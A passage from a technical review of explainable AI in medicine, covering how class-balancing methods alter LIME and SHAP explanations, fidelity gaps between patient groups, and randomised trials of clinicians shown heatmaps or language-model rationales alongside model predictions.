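Another way to balance data is oversampling, which adds cases of the rare outcome by copying real ones or creating artificial ones. SMOTE, a popular method, creates each artificial case by blending a real case with a similar one. *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Stando, Cavus and Biecek, 2023) compared six methods: two kinds of undersampling, three of oversampling and one hybrid. It applied each to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, using simulated data and 21 real data sets. Most of the real data sets are not medical, though one concerns mammograms.

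One study measured how much balancing the data changed the shape of a model's partial dependence plots by subtracting the original model's curve from the balanced model's curve at each point and taking the standard deviation of the differences. For example, if the original model predicts risks of 10%, 20% and 30% at three ages and the balanced model predicts 30%, 40% and 50%, every difference is 20 points. The standard deviation is then zero, which indicates no change in shape. If the balanced model instead predicts 30%, 20% and 10%, the differences are 20, 0 and −20 points, and the standard deviation is 20 points.

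In the simulations, balancing changed the models more when the original data were more skewed or noisier. On the real data, Near Miss undersampling generally caused the largest changes, and it sometimes made performance much worse. Random undersampling, the method in the lung cancer study, improved performance most but also changed the curves. In one data set, it completely changed the character of a random forest's curves. The random forest's good result in the lung cancer study may therefore not carry over to other data. XGBoost changed least when the researchers balanced the data by copying random cases, and they consider that combination safe.

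Balancing also changed the logistic regression models considerably on the real data. Stando and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is biased towards a balanced distribution, but their measure may exaggerate the effect. If smoking triples the odds of a disease in a logistic regression, it raises a 1% risk to 2.9%. After balancing has pushed the starting risk up to 50%, the same tripling raises it to 75%. The weight for smoking is identical in both models, but the measure shows a change in behaviour because the predicted risk rises by 25 percentage points instead of 1.9. An auditor can avoid the problem by plotting the logarithm of the odds instead of the risk. The curves for these two models would then be parallel, and the measure would be zero.

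*An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (2024) tested whether it is safer to balance the data only partly, say to 20% cases instead of 50%. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that perform about equally well but behave differently. The study found no significant relationship between the degree of balancing and how much the models' predictions or importance rankings differed, and concluded that partial balancing does not solve the problem. A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, and the degree of balancing clearly mattered in the lung cancer study. But a developer can't assume that limited undersampling will leave the explanations mostly unchanged.

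### Patient groups with little data

Some groups of patients are rare in the data even when the disease is not, and undersampling can greatly reduce their numbers. A group with average risk that makes up 2% of the people in the lung cancer training data would include about 135 people with cancer and 22,000 without. Undersampling to equal numbers would leave about 135 of each. Rai and colleagues did not compare such groups, but other researchers have tested whether explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others.

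*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats an explanation as a simple model that imitates the black box. It defines the explanation's fidelity as how well its predictions match the black box's, for instance how often both make the same yes-or-no prediction. Fidelity covers only part of faithfulness, but it is easy to measure separately for each group.

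Overall agreement can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose LIME's linear models agree with the black box for 95% of men and 85% of women, and a tenth of the patients are women. Overall agreement is then 94%, which looks reassuring but is nine points higher than agreement for women.

The researchers trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four data sets. One contained 21,139 intensive-care patients, and the models predicted which of them would die. The other three concerned income, law students' bar exam results and criminal reoffending. The results for LIME's explanations of the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement, were:

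| Prediction | Groups compared | Largest shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For logistic regression, no gap was larger than 2.4 points, probably because LIME's linear models can imitate it more easily.

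The intensive-care result offers only weak reassurance, because high agreement on yes-or-no answers is easy to achieve when deaths are rare. An explanation that predicted survival for everybody would agree with the black box about most patients. The fidelity gap between men and women was larger when measured by AUC, which here shows how well the explanation ranks patients the black box expects to die above the others. When a small decision tree imitated the intensive-care logistic regression, the gap was 1.2 points by agreement and 8.1 by AUC. A hospital should therefore check both agreement and AUC.

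SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every input. This follows from completeness and doesn't mean that SHAP is equally informative for everyone. The rising, flat and falling sepsis models would also pass this test. Significant gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs, as charts for busy clinicians usually do.

#### Why the gaps arise

The evidence is mixed on whether small groups get worse explanations because the training data include fewer of their members. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the least faithful explanations was not always the smallest. Gaps between groups also remained when they trained the black-box model on equal numbers from each group.

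They tried two ways to reduce the gaps by changing the explanation instead. For LIME, they fitted each linear model twice, giving extra weight the second time to the artificial cases that the first fit got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks in three of the four data sets. For decision trees, they balanced the groups by repeating members of the smaller ones. This did not help consistently, and it made the gap substantially larger for the logistic regression model on the intensive-care data.

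Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulations to separate the possible causes. They created 20,000 artificial people in two groups, trained neural networks and logistic regressions, and measured how LIME's fidelity differed between the groups. They changed one feature of the data at a time:

- **Group size.** They varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. If the model did not use group membership as an input, the gap stayed at about 0.2 percentage points. If it did, the gap reached at most 1.6 points.
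- **Missing ranges.** They removed members of the disadvantaged group with low values of one input, as if a hospital had data on only its older women. When the training data covered just 20% of the full range, the gap for a neural network that used group membership was about 4.5 points, compared with 0.2 at full coverage.
- **Different meanings.** They made the same input value predict different outcomes in the two groups. With a large difference, the gap for a neural network that did not use group membership was 27.6 points.
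- **A missing input.** They left out an input that directly affected the outcome. The gap for a neural network rose to about 1.6 points when the effect was strong.

In medicine, the same input value often means different things for different groups. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL is low for a man but normal for a woman. A model without sex as an input has to infer it from other values, such as height, and the resulting function may be too complicated for LIME's linear approximation. In the simulation, giving the neural network the group membership cut the gap from 27.6 points to 5.9. Developers sometimes remove sex or race from a model to make it fairer, but these results suggest that doing so can make explanations less faithful for one group.

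The evidence from real data is less clear. When Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on the income data, some results were the opposite of the simulated ones. For example, leaving out gender slightly reduced the gap between men and women in the test of different meanings. The simulated figures are therefore a poor guide to how large the gaps would be in a hospital. The study also tested only LIME and used no clinical data. Still, it gives developers a reason not to assume that recruiting more patients from a small group will fix the explanations for that group, especially if the new patients cover the same narrow range as the old ones.

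Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the models on the intensive-care data using ten inputs that contained almost no information about the patient's sex. The gaps in agreement fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but gaps in AUC of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees. Only about 3% of the new models' predictions were deaths, and the researchers think this imbalance affected the AUC figures. They left it to later work to study how class imbalance within each group affects the explanations for that group.

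#### What a hospital can measure

It isn't yet clear how much harm these fidelity gaps do. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who uses a model with explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between the accuracy of decisions about men and about women. But they based their assumptions about how people respond to explanations on experiments with a different task, and they call for studies with real users.

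A survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that fairness requires both equal attributions for different groups and what it calls epistemic fairness, meaning that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them. It also argues that nobody can establish from observational data whether explanations are fair without making causal assumptions.

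Measuring fidelity gaps is a more modest goal and requires no causal assumptions. A hospital can compare how often the explanation's predictions match the model's in each patient group. The main difficulty is finding enough patients in small groups. If the predictions match for 45 of 50 patients, fidelity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side would take nearly 400 patients. These can include recent patients whose outcomes are still unknown, because the comparison uses only predictions.

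## Whether the skewed-data results show a fault in the explanation or in the model

If a model trained on skewed data gets a different explanation from one trained on balanced data, the explanation method may have described one of them badly, which would be a fault in the safety check. But the two models may really differ, and the method may have described both correctly, in which case the check was working.

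*Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* describes its results as a "critical vulnerability in current XAI techniques". But the study always compares explanations of different models. Rai and colleagues themselves say that different training data produce a different model, which makes different predictions for LIME's artificial patients. If so, LIME's coefficients should change, because coefficients that stayed the same would be unfaithful to the new model.

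The XGBoost model's erratic age curve is the clearest example. A partial dependence plot averages the model's own predictions, so this model's average prediction did jump up and down with age. A developer who saw the curve, distrusted the model and retrained it would have used the plot as intended. However, the plot's vertical axis covered a much smaller range than the one for the balanced model, which makes small fluctuations look large.

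### What undersampling does by itself

Some of the difference between the models follows arithmetically from undersampling. The data available for training included 6,730 people with lung cancer and 1,112,055 without. Undersampling to equal numbers keeps everyone with cancer but only about one in 165 of the others, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by about 165 in every group of similar patients. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 older smokers have cancer, a risk of 1.5%. After undersampling, all 15 remain but only about six of the other 985 do, so the risk in the new data is 15/21, or about 71%.

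The calculation also works in reverse. If q is the risk from a model trained on undersampled data and β is the share of people without the disease who were kept, the risk in the original population is

p = βq / (βq − q + 1)

*Computational analysis of mRNA expression profiling in the inner ear* uses this formula to correct the probabilities of a classifier trained on undersampled data. Here β is about 0.006, and the formula turns 72% back into 1.5%.

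In a logistic regression, the log-odds of disease equal an intercept plus the sum of each input times its weight. Multiplying the odds by 165 adds 5.1, the natural logarithm of 165, to the intercept and leaves the weights unchanged. SHAP values on the log-odds scale don't include the intercept, so they stay the same as long as the background data do. If the weight for age is 0.05 per year and a patient is 20 years older than the background average, age gets an attribution of 1.0 in both models.

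On the probability scale, which Rai and colleagues used, the effect of the same weight depends on the predicted risk. The slope of the predicted risk is the weight multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the risk. At a risk of 50%, one more year of age adds 1.25 percentage points. At 0.6%, it adds only 0.03 points, about 42 times less. Both figures are correct, because each describes how much its model's output changes.

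Smaller attributions are not necessarily worse. LIME's weight for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01 in the patient whose explanations Rai and colleagues published. But the average prediction of the XGBoost model trained on skewed data was never much above 1.5% at any age. An age effect of 15 percentage points would have seriously exaggerated the role of age for most patients, whereas one point is about what the age curve implies.

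The shrinkage is smaller for patients at higher risk. An input that raises the risk from 0.3% to 0.6% in the original population raises it by about 17 points in the balanced data, or 56 times as much. One that raises the risk from 2% to 4% raises it by about ten points in the balanced data, only five times as much. This may be why SHAP's value for smoking fell only from 0.16 to 0.05 in the same patient, who had COPD and breathlessness and was probably at well above average risk.

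### What a shift in the odds cannot explain

If undersampling only multiplied everyone's odds by 165, patients would stay in the same order of risk and the AUC would not change. Yet the AUC of the XGBoost model and the neural network fell as cancer cases became rarer. Multiplying the odds also can't make a risk that rises steadily with age for every patient become erratic. These two kinds of model must have learned something different when trained on the skewed data, and a faithful explanation would have to show that difference.

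A shift also can't change the ranking of inputs on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, attributions don't all shrink by exactly the same factor, so two inputs with nearly equal attributions can swap places. This could account for a few changes near the bottom of a top-ten list, but probably not for rank agreement below 10%.

The random forest result is harder to interpret, because the model's rank agreement fell as far as the others' even though its AUC and curves held up. This is the result in the study most likely to indicate a fault in LIME or SHAP. However, two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* compared sets of models with nearly the same accuracy. Balancing the data made the models in a set disagree more often about individual cases, but it did not significantly change how much their importance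 rankings differed. That study used permutation importance rather than SHAP, so it is only weak evidence that something other than imbalance changes the rankings.

The similar decline for patients with and without cancer also suggests that the models changed. If LIME and SHAP were worse at explaining predictions for the rare outcome, the lists for cancer patients should have changed more than the lists for patients without cancer.

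### The balanced model as a reference

Rai and colleagues used a balanced model as their reference. Stando and colleagues used the model trained on the original data and treated any difference in the balanced model's curves as an effect of balancing. They calculated all the curves on the same unaltered test data, so the differences had to come from the models. The same kind of disagreement is therefore evidence against skewed data in one study and against balancing in the other.

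Research on prediction mostly supports using the original data. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested undersampling and two kinds of oversampling with logistic regression. One test used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour on or near an ovary, a fifth of whom had cancer. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. The models trained on the original data were well calibrated, but every balanced model greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. If doctors had used the balanced models to refer women with a predicted risk of 30% or more for specialist surgery, the result would have been worse than referring nobody, once the harm of unnecessary referrals was counted.

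The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to every predicted log-odds to make the average risk correct. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the predictions are too high. If undersampling only shifts the odds, the intercept should be the logarithm of the ratio of people with the outcome to people without it. For the lung cancer data, that would be −5.1.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, make it possible to check this on real patients. They retrained models on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in total, then tested them on data with the original proportions. The expected intercepts in this table come from the ratio alone:

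| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Expected intercept | Intercept: original data | Intercept: undersampled | AUC: original data | AUC: undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
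| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The match was close even for models other than logistic regression. It was poorer in some of the other data sets, including one where a random forest was badly calibrated before any undersampling. Across all the models, undersampling changed the AUC by a median of −0.004, which was not statistically significant. All three balancing methods increased the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling raised XGBoost's score from 0.027 to 0.184.

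Undersampling sometimes gives a higher AUC than the original data. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 kinds of data set and trained six types of model. When 2% of patients had the outcome, undersampling lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.82 to 0.79 but raised the random forest's from 0.78 to 0.82. The AUC rose even more, from 0.71 to 0.84, for support vector machines, which separate two outcomes by drawing a boundary between them. Andersen and colleagues also found one case where undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest, which predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

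Developers can often repair the calibration afterwards. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (2024), Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues propose a correction that converts the inflated risks back to the original scale. In their simulations and in data from a stroke trial, the corrected predictions were generally much better calibrated and discriminated just as well. However, in simulations by Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, adjusting the intercept did not always restore calibration, because the predictions of some models trained on balanced data were also spread too widely.

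None of these studies measured LIME or SHAP. A balanced model can exaggerate everyone's risk and still rank the inputs sensibly, so the studies don't show that its explanations are wrong. But they do remove the main reason for treating the balanced model as the standard, and a well-calibrated model may differ from it for good reasons.

### Moving the decision threshold

Developers often balance data because a model trained on a rare disease seems never to detect it. If a program labels patients as high risk only when their predicted risk exceeds 50%, and nobody's does, it will label nobody. Balancing the data raises the predicted risks, so more patients exceed the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff also labels more patients as high risk, without changing the model.

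In the ovarian tumour data, the logistic regression trained on the original data found only 31% of the cancers at a threshold of 50%, with a specificity of 96%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues lowered the threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data. This made the model's sensitivity and specificity similar to those of the models trained on balanced data, which found 69% to 75% of the cancers at a threshold of 50%, with a specificity of 74% to 78%.

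Choosing a threshold also means deciding how many false alarms to accept. A doctor who acts on any risk of 10% or more accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. In the balanced lung cancer data, a threshold of 50% corresponds to a real risk of 0.6%, so a clinic that used it to order scans would in effect accept up to 165 unnecessary scans for each cancer found. That might be reasonable, but the clinic should make the choice knowingly. Changing the threshold on the original model makes the choice explicit and leaves the model and its explanations unchanged.

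Rai and colleagues chose a threshold for each model to balance sensitivity and specificity instead of using 50%, so their performance results don't have this problem. But they tested the models on equal numbers of people with and without cancer. This doesn't affect the AUC, but it means the results can't be used to tell whether the predicted risks would be right in general practice.

### How few cancer cases the skewed models had

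The design has a more serious limitation. Rai and colleagues gave every training set the same size, 13,460 people, so reducing the percentage with cancer also reduced the number of cancer patients:

| Share with cancer | People with cancer | People without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,730 | 6,730 |
| 20% | 2,692 | 10,768 |
| 5% | 673 | 12,787 |
| 1% | 135 | 13,325 |
| Original proportion (0.6%) | 82 | 13,378 |

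The "original" training set is therefore a small sample with the original proportions, not the original data. It leaves out almost 99% of the available cancer patients. The remaining 82 work out to about three per input for the 27 inputs, compared with 249 per input in the balanced set.

Such small numbers could produce irregular curves even without imbalance. Smoking status has nine levels, so the 82 patients average about nine per level. The 95% confidence interval for a count of nine runs from about four to 17, so the estimated risk at that level could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With 6,730 patients, the average is about 750 per level and the error is about 7%. The neural network's odd result, that heavy former smokers had the highest risk, may be due to just a few patients.

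A developer with these data would have no reason to train on only 82 cancer patients when they could use all 6,730, along with the 1.1 million people without cancer. The study did not test a model trained on the full data, so it can't show whether imbalance alone disturbs explanations when there are many cancer cases.

Rai and colleagues also did not compare two balanced models trained on different random samples, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation from retraining. That variation could be considerable, since Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in most of the data sets they surveyed. It is probably even larger at the original proportion. Two random draws of 82 cancer patients from 6,730 would have only about one patient in common, so the two models would be trained on almost entirely different cancer patients. Their top-ten lists might agree with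 each other no better than either agrees with the balanced model's list.

The statistical tests don't show whether the lists changed more than retraining alone would change them. Every skewed model's lists differed significantly from the balanced model's, but a model's lists match themselves perfectly, and almost any retrained model's lists will match them less closely.

Random lists would average about 2% for rank agreement and 23% for Jaccard similarity. SHAP's rank agreement below 5% is therefore close to chance, and a Jaccard similarity of 40% would be only about 17 percentage points above it.

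Rank agreement gives the tenth position as much weight as the first. Many of the inputs are conditions most patients don't have, such as a history of thyroid cancer, so the lower half of a patient's list may consist of inputs with tiny attributions whose order hardly matters. A score that gave more weight to large attributions would be more relevant to a doctor.

Rai and colleagues concede some of the study's other limits and recommend repeating it with oversampling or with matched patients. Those studies would be useful but would not provide the missing comparison between two balanced models.

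### Evidence of a fault in the explanation

Some studies avoid the problem of changing models. Liu and colleagues, for example, kept the network fixed and still saw SHAP's ranking change with the background data. But the two rankings measure slightly different things, so both could be correct.

*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) provides more direct evidence, though not from medicine. It examined a neural network that predicts frost, which was rare in the data. The researchers made altered copies of each case to compare how robust the explanations were for frost and non-frost cases. Random alterations moved the frost cases further from realistic data than the non-frost cases, and the researchers concluded that explanations of the rare outcome are particularly vulnerable.

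The same problem could affect LIME, which also makes randomly altered copies of a patient's data. But the frost study used explanation methods designed for neural networks and did not test LIME or SHAP. A model's predictions may also change more sharply around rare events, and a faithful explanation would then change sharply too.

### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The simplest test needs no retraining. A researcher subtracts 5.1 from every log-odds the balanced lung cancer model produces. The adjusted model ranks patients in the same order and uses the inputs in the same way, but its predicted risks are much closer to the real ones. The researcher then explains both models' predictions for the same patients, using the same background data.

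On the log-odds scale, the SHAP values should differ only by sampling error. On the probability scale, any change in the rankings must come from the low risks or from the explanation method, because the model has learned nothing new. The comparison would also test Rai and colleagues' theory that LIME fails when nearly all of its artificial patients get predictions close to zero. If LIME's lists barely changed, the low agreement in their study would have to come mainly from differences between the trained models.

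A second test would separate imbalance from the shortage of cancer cases by training four kinds of model:

| | Equal numbers | Original proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Few cancer cases | 82 with, 82 without | 82 with, 13,378 without |
| All cancer cases | 6,730 with, 6,730 without | 6,730 with, 1,112,055 without |

Rai and colleagues compared the bottom-left cell with the top-right one, which differ in both imbalance and number of cases. Comparing the two cells in the bottom row would show the effect of imbalance when there are many cases. The researcher should train perhaps 20 models in each cell on different random samples, or with different random seeds if the cell uses all the data. If two models from the same cell agree no better than models from different cells, imbalance is not the cause.

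Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* shows how to account for noise from the explanation methods. Patel kept one random forest fixed and, before changing anything, reran SHAP and LIME with different random seeds to see how much the explanations varied by themselves. Patel also recorded changes in the predictions separately. Grouping ages into bins changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a SHAP change larger than almost all of the run-to-run noise. Patel still could not attribute these changes to SHAP alone, because binning the ages is mathematically the same as giving SHAP a slightly different person and slightly different background data, so the fixed model received different inputs.

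The last step is to compare the explanations with the models' behaviour. For each patient, the researcher changes single inputs, such as smoking status, and a few combinations of inputs, and records how much each model's prediction changes. If smoking falls from second to eighth in SHAP's list and changing it also has much less effect than changing the other inputs, the explanation correctly reflects a real difference between the models. If smoking falls in the list but has as much effect relative to the other inputs as before, the explanation is more likely to be at fault.

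## Randomised experiments with clinicians

An experiment can show whether explanations help clinicians overrule wrong predictions without also overruling more correct ones. To do so, it must include some wrong predictions and a comparison group that sees the same predictions without the explanations. Many published experiments lack one or the other.

### Heatmaps of a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and others met both conditions in a 2023 trial published in *JAMA* and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD was a cause. Accuracy was the share of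 these judgements that were correct.

According to the medical news site MDedge, the first two of the nine cases came without a model, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six cases, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

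One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. To get heatmaps that matched this bias, the researchers trained a network to estimate age from X-rays and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a clinician who took the heatmap seriously had good reason to reject the prediction.

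Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, and the heatmaps reduced that loss by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes a small harm and a benefit of five or six points, which would be worth having, so the common summary that "explanations did not help" is a little too strong. The interval does rule out the heatmaps reversing the whole loss, since its upper limit is less than two thirds of 11.3. If the true benefit is 2.3 points, clinicians would still lose about nine points, and a trial of this design would need more than 4,000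 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

The heatmaps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model, so there is no clear sign that they helped clinicians tell a sound model from a biased one.

This result is more discouraging than it first looks because the heatmaps were unusually informative. Unlike the heatmaps that Chapagai and colleagues tested, they highlighted a plainly wrong area, and some clinicians still followed the prediction. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. However, each participant saw only three biased predictions. Someone who used the model for a month might notice, with or without heatmaps, that all the oldest patients seemed to have pneumonia.

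### Written rationales

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of model output in two experiments on skin disease. In one, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, of which the model got ten right and two wrong.

The plain output was a prediction with the model's confidence. The other outputs added a GradCAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. A neural network made the predictions, but a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the rationales. The rationales were therefore arguments for the network's answer and could not show how the network had reached it.

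These are the changes in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the model's output:

| Output | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people follow the model more. The written rationale had the best overall result only because the model was right five times out of six. If the model had been wrong half the time, people with rationales would have lost about four points overall, compared with three for people who saw the plain prediction.

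Xu and colleagues estimate the extra harm from rationales at 4.8 points after adjusting for differences between participants. The effect is statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the same main figures for the published version, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

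One of the misleading rationales concerned an irregular but harmless mole that the network had classified as melanoma. The rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a real warning sign for melanoma and was partly true here. Xu and colleagues report that the rationales rarely included invented signs and more often cited genuine criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. Lay people could hardly have caught this. They also followed correct predictions more readily with a rationale than with a heatmap or similar images, even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

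People with medical training can be misled in the same way. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time, and students earned more for better estimates. Half the students saw the advice with a written rationale.

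The rationales raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 points because the advice was right much more often than wrong. If the two effects stayed the same, rationales would raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the rationales worked, even though they made it harder for students to reject wrong advice.

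The rationales also made students more certain. When the advice was wrong, their average confidence rose from 0.840 without a rationale to 0.886 with one, on a scale where 1 means placing all their confidence in a single drug. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to how people judge explanations. People who are unsure tend to hesitate or hedge, so listeners learn to treat a fluent explanation as a sign of a sound answer, but a language model writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong.

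Telling students how likely the advice was to be right did not protect them from being misled by the rationale. Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the rest saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the advice was wrong, the rationale reduced performance by 3.1 points in the first group and 6.6 in the second. Khanna and colleagues think the probabilities created doubt, which the rationale then removed.

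They suggest giving explanations only when the model is very confident. They calculated the estimated benefit from the experiment and did not test the policy on anyone. The policy also has an obvious weakness as a safety measure, because a confident mistake would come with a persuasive argument.

### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The other experiment by Xu and colleagues seems much more reassuring. They showed 12 photographs of skin disease to each of 153 primary care physicians, who typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The model was right about 79% of the time. It raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnoses by about 21 percentage points. Its wrong predictions changed accuracy by no more than about two points, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise to resist the model's errors.

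But the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%. The task was very hard, since they had to name the disease from a photograph, without a history or an examination. A wrong prediction can lower accuracy only in cases the physician would otherwise have got right. The 153 physicians saw roughly 380 wrong predictions in total. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly on their own, the wrong predictions could have turned only about 44 correct diagnoses into errors, or 11 for each kind of output. The lay people's unaided accuracy was 69.7%, so wrong predictions could lower it much further.

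Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the model predicts eczema, and the patient has Lyme disease. If the physician switches to eczema, they have followed a wrong prediction, but their score stays at zero. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of resistance.

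Xu and colleagues' measure of deference has a similar problem. They call participants deferential if they got no case right when the model was wrong. A physician who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and so count as deferential. This makes it hard to interpret the paper's finding that deferential physicians had lower accuracy before seeing the model, because people who know less dermatology are more likely to be labelled deferential even if they never defer.

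To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. The proportion classed as deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). This supports the idea that experience protects people from deferring, although students would also be classed as deferential more often simply because they know less.

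Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when they saw only a prediction. In the preprint, the plain prediction raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the written rationale by 17.7, but the interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the plain prediction to 4.4 in favour of the rationale. The one significant benefit of the rationales was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 for physicians working without the model. A physician who knows when to be unsure is more likely to ask for a second opinion, so this could improve safety even if the diagnoses are no better.

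### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. One group worked alone, and the others saw an answer from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

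Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who saw the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes.

The paper's figures on how often radiologists followed the advice don't support this well. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning. With the standard answer, they did so in 30.6% of cases if the accompanying text was also wrong and 25.0% if it was right. So the reasoning did not make them reject wrong diagnoses more often. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often with the reasoning, in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% with the standard answer.

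Part of the improvement also came from the model, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. Radiologists followed its correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so this gain could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. They first used a regression to adjust for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage. They then kept only the cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three forms. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer, a difference that was no longer significant. The second test is easier to trust, although leaving out cases also makes a real effect harder to detect. The advantage also fell just short of significance when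 they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

Lists of possible diagnoses had the worst effect on radiologists' ability to catch errors. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering any that aren't on it.

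### Boxes, example images and differences between clinicians

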